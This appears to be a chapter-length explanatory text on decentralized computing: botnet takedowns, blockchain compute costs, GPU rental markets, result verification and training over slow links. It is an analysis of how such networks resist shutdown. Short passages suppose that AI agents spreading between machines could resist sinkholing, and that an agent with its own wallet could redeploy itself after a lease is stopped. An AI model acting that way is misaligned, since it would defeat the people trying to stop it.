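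BitTorrent appeared in 2001. At first, people sharing a file needed a server called a tracker to find each other. Later versions could use a distributed hash table based on Kademlia instead. Courts have since closed websites and trackers, but closing any one server would not stop all BitTorrent transfers.

File-sharing networks connected millions of computers but didn't run programs for their users. One reason is that files are much easier to check than computations. Whoever publishes a file on BitTorrent also publishes a hash of each piece, so a downloader can accept a piece from a stranger and discard it if its hash doesn't match. This works because the publisher already has the correct file, whereas nobody can publish the hash of an answer that nobody has computed yet. Running a stranger's program is also riskier than storing a stranger's song, and file sharers had less to gain from it.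 BitTorrent users got the films they wanted, but they would have got nothing for running another user's calculation unless that user paid them.

### Finding and counting botnets

Criminals avoided these difficulties because they didn't need the owners' agreement and the work they gave the machines hardly needed checking. If one hijacked computer in ten fails to send its spam, the spammer loses very little.

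Most botnets received commands from a central server, which police and security companies learned to find and shut down. From 2006, some operators switched to peer-to-peer networks. In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues studied all eleven peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012. They counted the machines, or bots, in two ways. A "crawler" requested a list of other bots from each bot it could reach, then did the same with the bots on those lists. A "sensor" imitated a bot and waited for others to contact it. The table shows how many internet addresses each method found in one day. Sality and ZeroAccess mainly installed other malicious software, while Gameover ZeuS stole banking passwords.

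| Botnet | Found by crawler | Answered crawler | Contacted sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (four networks) | 1,154,329 | 278,531 | 1,403,749 |
| Gameover ZeuS | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 |

For Sality, the sensor found about 40 times as many addresses as the crawler. Most infected computers were behind firewalls or home routers, so the crawler couldn't reach them, but they could still contact the sensor. The number of addresses can differ from the number of machines, though, because home connections often change address. In Gameover ZeuS, whose bots had their own ID numbers, the count of IDs over a day levelled off near 140,000. The population also kept changing, with up to 25,000 new infections a day.

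So outsiders could roughly measure these networks even without a server to inspect. Rossow and colleagues point out that a bot has to cooperate with other bots but cannot reliably tell whether they are genuine. Investigators could therefore join the network by posing as bots.

Defenders use the same weakness to disrupt a botnet. In "sinkholing", they get the bots to replace their contacts with the defenders' own machines. The computers remain infected, but the criminals' orders no longer reach them, and the defenders get a list of their addresses to pass on to internet providers. Sinkholing works because bots wait for orders, so it would do much less against AI agents that spread between machines and decided for themselves what to do.

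Rossow and colleagues built prototypes of such attacks for all four botnet families then active. They judged Kelihos and ZeroAccess open to disruption, but Sality and Gameover ZeuS highly resilient. Every family was vulnerable to at least one kind of countermeasure. However, defenders first had to work out each network's private protocol, and a network of a million machines could tie up their equipment for a long time. Successful operations didn't always last. Researchers sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, and a third was running by the end of that year.

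### Storm, 2007 to 2008

The Storm botnet appeared in January 2007. Its first version used Overnet, an existing file-sharing network built on Kademlia, which the bots shared with ordinary users. The bots looked up their instructions in the distributed hash table the same way those users' programs looked up songs. Outside estimates of Storm's size ranged from tens of thousands of machines online at once to tens of millions in total.

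Researchers found that they could predict where in the table the next orders would appear, and that they could block the bots from finding them. In 2008 another group showed that anyone could make the bots download and run a program, because the bots didn't check who had sent it. In principle, somebody could have used this to clean every infected machine, but according to Rossow and colleagues, security researchers considered it unethical to disinfect other people's computers remotely, since a mistake could damage them.

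Microsoft did have the owners' permission, through the removal tool that comes with Windows updates. In September 2007 the tool removed Storm from about a quarter of a million computers. Storm faded during 2008, seemingly more because computers were cleaned and its operators moved on than because of any police operation. A new botnet called Waledac, which researchers generally consider Storm's successor, appeared in December 2008.

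### Conficker, 2008 to 2015

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It began to spread in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed the fix. A year later, the first versions were still on between five and thirteen million computers, according to *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a Rendon Group study that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for.

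Every day, each infected machine generated the same list of 250 website addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. Conficker's author needed to register only one of those addresses to give orders to the whole botnet. Researchers worked out how the program made its lists, so they could register the addresses first. A small company, Support Intelligence, did this at its own expense until January 2009, when it asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), by an ICANN security specialist, describes a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February at which ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and the companies that manage .com and similar endings agreed on a joint plan. The alliance became the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Conficker's author.

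The author reacted within weeks. In late February, researchers identified a new version that would start generating 50,000 addresses a day on 1 April, under the endings of more than 100 countries. The group had under three weeks to persuade the managers of those endings to help, and some would not block anything without a court order. The group still blocked most of the addresses, but by then nearly a million machines had received the new version. These machines could also pass updates directly to each other, so blocking addresses was no longer enough. On 7 April, many of them received software that sent spam and tried to sell fake antivirus programs. That software removed itself in early May, and nobody detected any more harmful use of the botnet by the author.

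The people who fought Conficker regarded this as a success because the author never gained full control of the millions of machines. Some of them wondered whether the publicity had scared the author off, in which case the blocking would deserve less credit. Piscitello judges that blocking addresses "does not scale", because an author can easily generate more of them and every new address ending requires another organisation to cooperate.

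Private companies and volunteers did most of the work, and public authorities did not lead the response. Piscitello lists the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department among those who monitored the worm before the group was formed, so a participant quoted by Route Fifty (2011) exaggerated in describing the US government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". By the time of the Rendon Group's study, nobody had publicly identified the worm's author.

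Most of the infected computers stayed infected. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the defenders' own records to follow the clean-up. After six years, Conficker was still on nearly a million machines, though the attackers had long since abandoned it. Some internet providers may have decided that contacting customers about a botnet nobody controlled wasn't worth the trouble. But Asghari and colleagues found that some of the same machines also had Gameover ZeuS, so an old infection could signal that a computer was open to new ones.

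### Gameover ZeuS, 2011 to 2014

The Gameover ZeuS botnet appeared around September 2011 and stole online banking passwords. By 2014 it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and the FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million. These figures come from *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware*, the U.S. Department of Justice's June 2014 announcement of the takedown.

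Rossow and colleagues had explained the year before why this botnet would be hard to stop. If a bot lost contact with the peer-to-peer network for a week, it fell back on a changing list of website addresses. Defenders who took over only the network would lose it again, and those who blocked only the addresses would leave the network running. A lasting takedown would have to take over the network and block the addresses at the same time, with help from the companies that manage the addresses.

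In late May 2014 the defenders did this. A federal court in Pittsburgh authorised them to redirect the infected machines to substitute servers and collect the machines' addresses. Police seized the addresses of the backup websites, and Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation, then received the traffic from those sites. Police from eleven other countries and the European Cybercrime Centre took part. Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike provided the technical help, and researchers from both companies had co-written Rossow's study. At least 13 other companies and organisations assisted, mostly with clean-up. The botnet had been running for about two years and eight months.

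In July, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that "all or nearly all" of the active infected computers were now communicating only with the substitute server. The number of infected machines had fallen by 31%. More than two-thirds of them therefore still had the program, but the criminals could no longer reach it.

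The criminals then started again. On 10 July researchers found spam carrying a new program that contained about 90% of Gameover ZeuS's code, as Krebs on Security (2014) reported. The new program relied on central control instead of a peer-to-peer network. According to Sophos, defenders still controlled the old network, so the operators had to infect computers from scratch. American prosecutors had charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the original botnet, but the U.S. Department of Justice later acknowledged that he was still at large.

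### Takedowns since then

Police have become faster and better organised, but they still tend to have only partial success. In four days of May 2025, European and North American police took down about 300 servers and 650 website addresses in Operation Endgame. One target, DanaBot, had infected more than 300,000 computers. American prosecutors charged 16 people, at least two of whom were in Russia and out of reach. DanaBot depended on servers that its operators controlled, so the police didn't have to take over a peer-to-peer network as they had in 2014. By November, security researchers had found a new version of DanaBot in use.

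In August 2023, someone sent out an update that disabled most of the bots in Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers and similar devices. No public account has established who sent it. Nearly two years later, a significant part of the network was still active, and Mozi was spreading to new devices.

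## Blockchains and markets for rented computing, 2009 to 2023

Users of file-sharing networks had no easy way to pay each other for running calculations. The fee on a card payment can exceed the value of an hour's use of a home computer, and the computer's owner has little hope of collecting a few cents from a stranger in another country. Bitcoin, which somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched in January 2009, let people send money over the internet without a bank. It also paid strangers to run computers, but only for one unusual calculation.

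### What Bitcoin's machines compute

Thousands of nodes keep copies of Bitcoin's record of payments, the blockchain. Machines compete to extend the record in a process called mining, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a new block of payments and collects a reward. Each machine makes an 80-byte summary of its proposed block, including a number it can change freely. It then applies a standard hash function, SHA-256, to the summary twice. The output looks like a random 256-digit binary number. If the output is below a target, the machine can add its block. Otherwise it changes the free number and tries again. The summary also depends on the address that will receive the reward, so a rival who sees the winning number cannot use it to claim the reward.

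The average number of tries per block is the network's "difficulty" times $2^{32}$. According to *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), a German market report, the difficulty fell to 134.82 trillion on 14 November 2026, which means

$$134.82 \times 10^{12} \times 2^{32} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{23}$$

tries. The same report puts the speed of all the miners together at about $10^{21}$ tries per second a week later, enough for a block every nine or ten minutes. Checking the winner's answer takes a single try. As CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Records Second-Largest Difficulty Drop of 2026* (2026) explains, the network resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, so that blocks keep arriving at the same pace however many miners join.

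The volunteers of distributed.net had also searched for a number that was hard to find and easy to recognise. Their key unlocked a message, whereas Bitcoin's winning numbers have no use outside Bitcoin, where they make cheating expensive. One person can open a million accounts for free but has to pay for a million machines, so Bitcoin gives miners influence in proportion to their computing power. Anyone who wanted to alter an old payment would have to redo all the work since that payment, faster than the other miners added to it. Since April 2024, the miner who wins each block has received a reward of 3.125 new bitcoins, worth about $180,000 at the price in late November 2026.

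Early miners used ordinary processors and then GPUs. From 2013 they bought chips with the SHA-256 calculation built into the circuits, which are far faster at hashing but can't do anything else. These chips cannot run AI (Wu 2026, *Where AI meets blockchain*), so mining companies that move into AI offer their buildings, cooling and grid connections instead. Eleven of them have committed about 2,700 megawatts of power to AI.

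### Ethereum and the price of repeating every step

Ethereum, which opened in July 2015, stores programs on its blockchain as well as payments. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out according to their own rules. When someone sends a contract an instruction, every node runs the program. According to *Ethereum Gas, Blocks, and the EVM Explained*, a programmer's guide, each node re-executes all the transactions in a block before accepting it. BOINC uses the same kind of replication, but with two copies instead of thousands. Users don't have to trust any particular machine, but adding nodes doesn't make Ethereum faster, because each one repeats the same work.

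A program that never finished would tie up every node, so Ethereum charges for each step, in a unit called gas. The sender sets a limit in advance. If the program reaches the limit before finishing, the nodes undo everything it did, and the sender still pays. A simple payment uses 21,000 gas, according to *Gas and fees*, a page on Ethereum's website. *Opcodes for the EVM*, a reference list on the same site, puts an addition at 3 gas and a multiplication at 5.

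Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two small ones, with 100 rows and 100 columns each, takes $100^3$, or a million, multiplications and about as many additions. That costs at least 8 million gas, before counting the steps that fetch the numbers from memory. The median price of gas on 26 November 2026 was 0.062 billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency, according to CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained*, and *Ether Kurs* (2026) gives the price of an ether on 2 December as $1,672. The multiplication therefore costs at least

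$$8{,}000{,}000 \times 0.062 \times 10^{-9} \times 1{,}672 \approx 0.83 \text{ dollars}$$

A GPU running at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s does the same two million operations in 20 billionths of a second. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, they cost about a hundred-billionth of a dollar, so Ethereum is roughly 75 billion times as expensive.

Even a very rich customer couldn't run a useful language model this way. The worked example in *Gas and fees* has a limit of 60 million gas per block, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. At 8 gas per weight, a model with 10 billion weights needs 80 billion gas for every token. That would fill 1,333 blocks, so the entire network would need nearly four and a half hours to produce one token. The minimum fee would also rise by 12.5% after every full block. In the example, about 100 full blocks, or 20 minutes, would raise it from 0.1 to more than 10,000 billionths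 of an ether.

The model would also first have to be stored on the blockchain. Saving a new 32-byte entry uses 22,100 gas, so storing the model's 40 gigabytes would fill every block for 64 days. Developers are testing an upgrade that would sharply raise the gas required for new storage, but as of late November 2026 they had not set a date for launching it on the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

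### Stopping The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. A smart contract on Ethereum held the members' money, and the members voted on how to spend it. By the end of its token sale in May 2016, the fund held ether worth about $150 million. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a mistake in the contract, which paid out a departing member's money before it reduced that member's balance. The attacker's contract requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, and the fund's contract paid again because it had not yet reduced the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

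Nobody could switch the contract off, including the people who wrote it. But its rules locked the withdrawn ether for about four weeks, and Ethereum's developers used that time to write node software that would move the ether to a contract from which members could reclaim it. The plan depended on the people who ran the nodes installing the new version. Most did, and the change took effect on 20 July. Others refused, arguing that a network that had reversed one contract could be pressured to reverse more. They continued to run the old version as a separate network, Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

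*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design paper about ownerless software, cites the case as evidence of how hard it is to halt even one contract. It is, but it also shows that a network with no central server could undo a theft in under five weeks. The conditions were unusually favourable. The money couldn't move in the meantime, and the fund held about a seventh of all ether, so a large part of the network had something to lose. Node operators would have much less reason to install a disputed update to stop a contract that harmed only outsiders.

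*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), notes that many later organisations of this type have a "security council", a small group whose keys can overturn the members' votes. Outsiders can also isolate a program that they can't stop. Hu and Fangting list options such as websites removing it and companies that issue dollar-backed tokens freezing its funds.

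### Renting a machine, from bid to payment

A cheaper design records only the agreement and payment on the blockchain and runs the job on a single machine. Golem, which raised money for this in 2016, began with rendering 3D scenes, where each image is an independent work unit. iExec followed in 2017. Render, which opened to the public in 2020, also rents GPUs to artists. Akash launched the same year to rent out general-purpose servers and added GPUs in 2023. GPUs were plentiful by then, because Ethereum's miners had used ordinary ones and many needed new customers after Ethereum gave up mining in September 2022. In 2023 io.net began combining GPUs from many owners into clusters for machine learning.

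Suppose a customer wants to rent one GPU on Akash for ten hours. The customer writes a short file that names the program to run, the memory and GPU it needs, and the highest acceptable price, say $2.50 an hour. The customer then posts this order to Akash's blockchain with a deposit of $50. Providers' computers read the order and bid $2.20, $1.90 and $1.60 an hour. The customer can choose any bid and takes the one for $1.60, and the blockchain records a lease. The customer sends the program directly to the provider, who starts it. With every new block, the provider earns a little of the deposit. After ten hours, the customer closes the lease and gets $34 back, and the provider collects $16, less any fee that the network takes. If the deposit had run out first, the lease would have ended automatically.

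This arrangement protects the provider well, since the money is there before the work begins, but it protects the customer less. The blockchain records how long the lease has lasted but nothing about the work, so if the machine is slower than promised or returns nonsense, the payments continue until the customer notices and leaves. A customer running a website would notice quickly, but a wrong answer to a long calculation could go undetected.

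### How much people use these markets

The markets' own capacity figures are a poor guide to how much of that capacity is used. Wu found that io.net listed 327,000 registered devices, but only 2,000 to 7,000 of them, or about 1 or 2%, were active on a typical day, depending on the measure. Some of the rest had registered long ago, and others were fakes added in a 2024 attack. Wu considers this gap too wide to take registered capacity at face value, even though any rental market has more machines than customers at a given moment. Wu also points out that no independent body monitors registered capacity.

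Akash earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025, and its dollar revenue fell in the following quarters, partly because its token lost value. If all of the first-quarter revenue had paid for GPUs at $2 an hour, it would have rented about 230 of them for the whole quarter, while a single large AI training run uses tens of thousands.

The networks also create tokens to pay providers, so a provider's income may come mostly from people who buy the token as an investment. Render destroys the tokens that customers spend and issues new ones to GPU owners. In 2025 it still issued more than it destroyed, although the gap narrowed sharply. Wu's most extreme example is Chutes, a part of the AI network Bittensor that paid out 20 to 40 times what it earned from customers. Large cloud companies also subsidised their early growth, so this doesn't prove that the markets will fail, but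 nobody yet knows how many machines would remain without the subsidy.

Customers are attracted mainly by low prices. In late 2025 Akash reported average savings of 70 to 85% compared with Amazon's cloud service, and a competitor, Theta, advertised 50 to 70%. Allen and colleagues warn that the price of a GPU-hour can be misleading, because a job that needs several machines may take much longer over the public internet. They recommend comparing the cost of a finished job, measured for example in tokens per dollar. They also suggest that these markets best suit work like summarising documents, where a customer can wait for the answer.

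### Repeating the work, with money at stake

Paid work allows a penalty that volunteer computing lacked. A market can require each worker to put down a deposit and confiscate it if the work is wrong. Suppose that a cheat gains $g$ from each fake result, and that the customer catches a fraction $p$ of the fakes. Cheating loses money on average if the deposit $d$ satisfies

$$p\,d > (1-p)\,g$$

If a fake result earns $10 and the customer repeats one job in ten, the deposit has to exceed $90 for cheating to lose money on average. Sarmenta's saboteurs could escape a ban by returning under new names, but here each new name needs a new deposit. The customer still pays for the repeated jobs, and a group that controls both copies of a job can still submit matching false results.

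Someone also has to settle disagreements, as BOINC's server does. A smart contract could take the deposit without a server, but it can't rerun a long computation on Ethereum to determine who should lose it.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Truebit, a system that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed in 2017, solves this with a dispute game. A worker posts an answer and a deposit, and anyone who gets a different answer can challenge it within a set time. Both sides have kept a hash of the program's memory after every step. The contract compares the hashes from the middle of the computation. If they match, the error must be in the second half, and otherwise it must be in the first. The contract then repeats the comparison within that half. In a program with 16 steps, the search might go like this:

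| Hashes compared after step | Match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 9 to 16 |
| 12 | no | 9 to 12 |
| 10 | no | 9 and 10 |
| 9 | yes | 10 |

Both sides now agree on the memory before step 10 but disagree on it after that step. The contract runs step 10 itself and takes the loser's deposit. Each comparison halves the range of steps in dispute, so a program with a billion steps needs only about 30 comparisons.

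If nobody objects, the blockchain does almost no work, but the customer has to wait for the challenge period to end. This period is typically about a week on Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that use dispute games to process ordinary Ethereum transactions more cheaply. The method also fails if no honest person repeats the computation. When workers never cheat, checkers never win a deposit and may stop checking. To keep them checking, Truebit's designers proposed having workers occasionally submit deliberate errors, with a large prize for whoever finds them.

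Neural networks add two further problems. The hash of the memory has to be updated with every write, and Allen and colleagues explain that the extra work grows with the logarithm of the memory's size. With a billion entries, each write requires about 30 more hash calculations. Different GPUs also add numbers in different orders and so round them differently, so two honest workers can get different hashes and one of them could lose a deposit. A system called Verde makes all GPUs use the same order. Another, TAO, lets the order vary and accepts differences within measured limits, which probably lets a cheat alter results slightly.

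### Proving that a computation is correct

For some calculations, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Suppose that a worker claims that the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$. In a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, the customer picks a random column of numbers $r$ and checks whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

With matrices of 100 rows and columns, this check takes three multiplications of 10,000 steps each, or 30,000 in total, compared with a million for the full product. If any entry in $C$ is wrong, and each number in $r$ is chosen at random from a million possibilities, the two sides will match at most one time in a million. The customer must choose $r$ only after receiving $C$, or the worker could design a wrong answer that passes.

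Modern proof systems apply related ideas to whole programs. The worker translates every step of the computation into equations and produces a short proof that all of them hold. A smart contract can check the proof, so the customer doesn't have to trust the worker, the chip maker or a second checker. Many systems can make it a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so a company can prove that it used a particular model without showing anyone the weights.

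The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a powerful cloud server took about a minute to prove one run of a network with 18 million weights. A model with 10 billion weights is more than 500 times as large. Newer systems can handle language models, but Allen and colleagues consider these systems early-stage, and proofs of training are much harder to produce. Most systems also replace decimals with whole numbers, so the proof covers a converted model that can give slightly different answers from the original.

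A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the customer's data from the machine that makes the proof, either, so the owner of a rented GPU could still copy it. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by splitting the data among several machines so that none of them can read it, but the best system in the survey took about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

### Sealing off part of the processor

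A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. The customer sends encrypted data, which the processor decrypts only inside this area. The processor then signs a statement about which program ran and what it produced, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A customer who knows the program's hash can check the statement without rerunning the program. iExec built its market partly around Intel's version.

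This method slows AI far less than the others do. According to Allen and colleagues, on Nvidia's chips it slows a model with 8 billion weights by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. It protects the data as well as the result.

Designers built these environments to resist malicious software, and they are weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In the server versions, the designers gave up some protection against tampering to handle more memory. Encrypting the same data at the same place in memory gives the same result each time in those versions, and an attack called TEE.Fail exploits this with a device placed between the processor and its memory. Microsoft and Google keep such devices out by guarding their data centres, but in a market for strangers' machines, the person the customer is guarding against has physical access. Software flaws have also let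 attackers forge the signed statements, and customers cannot rule out that a manufacturer secretly helps a spy agency forge them.

By 2023, none of these methods could reliably check a large AI computation on an untrusted owner's machine without much extra computation. The markets mostly relied on reputation, occasional tests, and dissatisfied customers leaving.

### Identity checks and central parts

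On Akash or Golem, a customer who pays in tokens needs only a wallet, which anyone can create without giving a name. Any identity check usually happens at the exchange where the customer buys the tokens. In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, decided that exchanges were money transmitters, which must identify their customers, but that people who only hold or spend virtual currency were not.

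The markets check the machines more closely. On Akash, an auditor can certify that a provider's hardware matches its description, and customers can limit their choice to certified providers. Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, has acted as an auditor. On Render, GPU owners must apply before they can join. These checks help customers avoid fake hardware, but they don't cover what a customer intends to run.

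Most of these markets also depend heavily on one company. Customers and GPU owners reach io.net through the company's own website and software. Render grew out of the company OTOY, and its first jobs used OTOY's rendering program. Akash depends less on one company because independent operators run the blockchain that holds its orders and payments, but many customers reach it through a website. Such websites and software can fail while the blockchain keeps running. Wu reports that in October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud service took the exchange Coinbase and several other platforms offline within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running.

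A single job is much easier to stop than the whole market because it runs on a known provider's machine, and that provider can end the lease by choice or under a court order. But a customer who still has money and a copy of the program can post the same order again and may have the program running on another machine within minutes. The customer could automate this step, and an AI agent with its own wallet could also do it.

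## Learning to train neural networks over slow connections, 2016 to 2024

In 2020, someone who rented a hundred GPUs from a hundred different owners could give each GPU a separate job, but couldn't use them together to train one large neural network. Volunteer projects had the same limitation. In Leela Chess Zero, for example, volunteers' computers played chess games, which make good work units, and a central server trained the network on those games.

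### Why home connections seemed too slow

Epoch AI works out what ordinary data parallelism would involve for DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. At each step, every node would have to send about twice the size of the gradient, with 32 bits for each entry. At 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for a home, that takes

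$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 32}{60 \times 10^6} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 8 days. The whole run would spend about 5,000 years on transfers. Even if the participants accepted a ten-minute wait at every step, the largest model they could train would have about 600 million weights.

More generally, if the nodes exchange $P$ numbers of $b$ bits each, do so $N$ times, and have links that carry $B$ bits per second, the transfers take

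$$T = \frac{2PbN}{B}$$

Participants can't do much about $B$. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers found ways to reduce $N$, $P$ and $b$, and later a way to keep computing while the data was being sent.

### Averaging less often

The first big reduction in $N$ came from research on phones. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to train models on people's photos and typing without collecting either. They expected phones to upload at a megabyte per second or less, and to take part only a few times a day, while charging and on Wi-Fi. Computation was a negligible constraint by comparison, so they looked for a method in which the phones did more of it between exchanges.

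In their method, federated averaging, a server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current weights. Each phone $k$ takes several training steps on its own $n_k$ examples and returns its new weights $w_k$. The server then averages the weights, giving more influence to phones with more examples:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples on the chosen phones. If each phone takes one step, using all its examples, this is the same as averaging the gradients. From the second step on, each phone computes its gradient from weights that differ slightly from those on the other phones, and the copies drift apart.

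McMahan and colleagues tested whether separately trained networks could be averaged, using pairs of networks that recognised handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full set of images than either network alone. This is probably because a network can store the same skill in many different arrangements of its weights, and averaging two unrelated arrangements ruins both. Federated averaging avoids the problem by starting every round from shared weights.

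In the largest test, a model learned to predict the next word in 10 million social-media posts, divided by author among more than 500,000 simulated phones. Federated averaging reached the target accuracy after 35 rounds of communication, compared with 820 when gradients were exchanged at every step. Across all the tests, it typically reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Differences between the phones' data could make this reduction smaller or larger. With handwritten digits, the reduction fell from at least 35-fold to about threefold when most phones had images of only two digits. With lines from Shakespeare's plays, it rose from 13-fold to 95-fold when each phone had the lines of a single role instead of a random mixture. Too many local steps could make a model stop improving or get worse. All these models were tiny, with fewer than 5 million weights.

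Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, provided some theory. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method of training in small steps on random examples. In local SGD, $K$ machines each take $T$ steps and average their weights every $H$ steps. If each machine uses one example per step, Stich's limit on the remaining error has two main parts. Without the constants, it is roughly

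$$\frac{1}{KT} + \frac{H^2}{T^2}$$

The $1/KT$ part is random noise, which more machines or more steps reduce. The $H^2/T^2$ part comes from the drift between the copies. Drift does little harm while its part is no larger than the noise, which requires

$$\frac{H^2}{T^2} \le \frac{1}{KT}, \quad\text{or}\quad H \le \sqrt{T/K}$$

With 16 machines and a million steps, $H$ could be as high as 250, so the machines would need to average 4,000 times instead of a million. (The missing constants could change these figures a lot.)

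The proof covers only problems with a single lowest point, so it doesn't apply to neural networks, whose error has many low points. For such problems, Stich cites a proof by Yu and colleagues that allows $H$ to grow only as $T^{1/4}/K^{3/4}$, which is about 4 in the same example. Later experiments trained language models with intervals of 100 or 500 steps, far beyond what Yu's proof supports, and the models still learned well.

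### Learning@home and DeDLOC

By 2020, the largest models no longer fit on one home computer. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) pointed out that the $250 million spent on OpenAI's GPT-3 cluster could buy 100,000 desktop computers with far more total computing power. Their design for using such computers, Learning@home, trains a "mixture of experts". This kind of network has layers made of many small networks, called experts, and a gating function that picks a few of them for each input. Different volunteers hold different experts, and each input is sent only to the machines that hold the chosen ones.

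The volunteers' machines find each other through Kademlia, a distributed hash table used in file sharing. The system arranges the experts in a grid so that it doesn't have to score every expert for every input. The gating function scores the rows and columns separately and picks the experts whose row and column scores have the highest sums. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns therefore needs 2,000 scores instead of a million. If a chosen expert doesn't respond in time, the system averages the outputs of the others. The machines also start on new batches without waiting for old ones to finish, so their corrections may be slightly out of date. This does less harm than in an ordinary network because two inputs usually go to different experts.

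Ryabinin and Gusev ran their tests without volunteers. They put four GPUs in one place, added artificial delays, and found that training was nearly as fast with delays approaching 200 milliseconds as with none. Three rented GPUs in the western US, the eastern US and western Europe gave similar results. In a simulation, a small language model still learned when messages took a second on average and a tenth of the requests failed. Ryabinin and Gusev also warned that criminals could train models on botnets, the networks of hacked computers already used to mine cryptocurrencies.

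A year later, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues did train a model with volunteers, in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (2021). Their system, DeDLOC, uses data parallelism with very large batches to reduce the number of steps. Each computer processes examples at its own pace until the group has enough for one batch, and then the computers average their gradients and take a step together. A slow computer contributes fewer examples but doesn't delay the others much. The result is mathematically the same as large-batch training in a data centre.

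DeDLOC also gives each machine a role that suits it. A computer with a fast connection and no GPU, for example, can average other people's gradients. With several hundred volunteers, at least one had network trouble in most steps, and a single failure could have spoiled the average for everybody. DeDLOC therefore averages in small groups. Sixteen computers can be treated as a four-by-four grid. Each row averages its gradients, and then each column averages the results, which gives every computer the average of all sixteen. If a machine fails, it directly affects only its own group.

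Forty volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers, used the system to train a Bengali language model on 91 devices, with 15 to 35 usually active at once. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017. The model sorted news articles by topic with 92% accuracy, slightly better than XLM-R, a multilingual model with 560 million weights trained on 500 data-centre GPUs. It did slightly worse than XLM-R on a test of recognising names.

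The model had only 17 million weights, because its design reuses the same weights in every layer. By the formula above, exchanging its gradients takes about 18 seconds on a 60-megabit connection. Diskin and colleagues also added 16 rented cloud GPUs to the run, and many volunteers may have used the free cloud services that the instructions suggested. All this hardware was less than twice as fast as eight GPUs, which fit in a single server. The system admitted only people on an approved list.

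### Why larger models suit slow links better

In DeDLOC, every computer has to hold the whole model and exchange a gradient as large as the model. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) returned to pipeline parallelism, in which each computer holds only some of the layers, and showed that this method needs less communication relative to computation as models grow.

Suppose that a node holds one layer, which takes in $n$ numbers for each token and puts out $n$ new ones. The layer has $n^2$ weights, one for each pair of an input and an output. To process $m$ tokens, the node does $mn^2$ multiplications, and it then sends $mn$ numbers to the next node. The ratio between computing and communication is

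$$\frac{mn^2}{mn} = n$$

If $n$ doubles, the node does four times as much computing but sends only twice as much data, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting. Under data parallelism, the node would instead exchange a gradient with $n^2$ entries, which gives

$$\frac{mn^2}{n^2} = m$$

This ratio depends on the batch size and doesn't improve with a wider model, which is why DeDLOC needed such large batches. Ryabinin and colleagues call their observation the "square-cube law" because, when $m = n$, communication grows with $n^2$ and computation with $n^3$.

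They measured the effect on GPUs connected at 500 megabits per second. The table gives the share of time that each GPU spent computing.

| Numbers per token ($n$) | No added delay | 100-millisecond delay |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288, as in GPT-3 | 82% | 60% |

The GPUs running the widest layers were busy most of the time even with a delay of 100 milliseconds, which is typical for a connection between continents.

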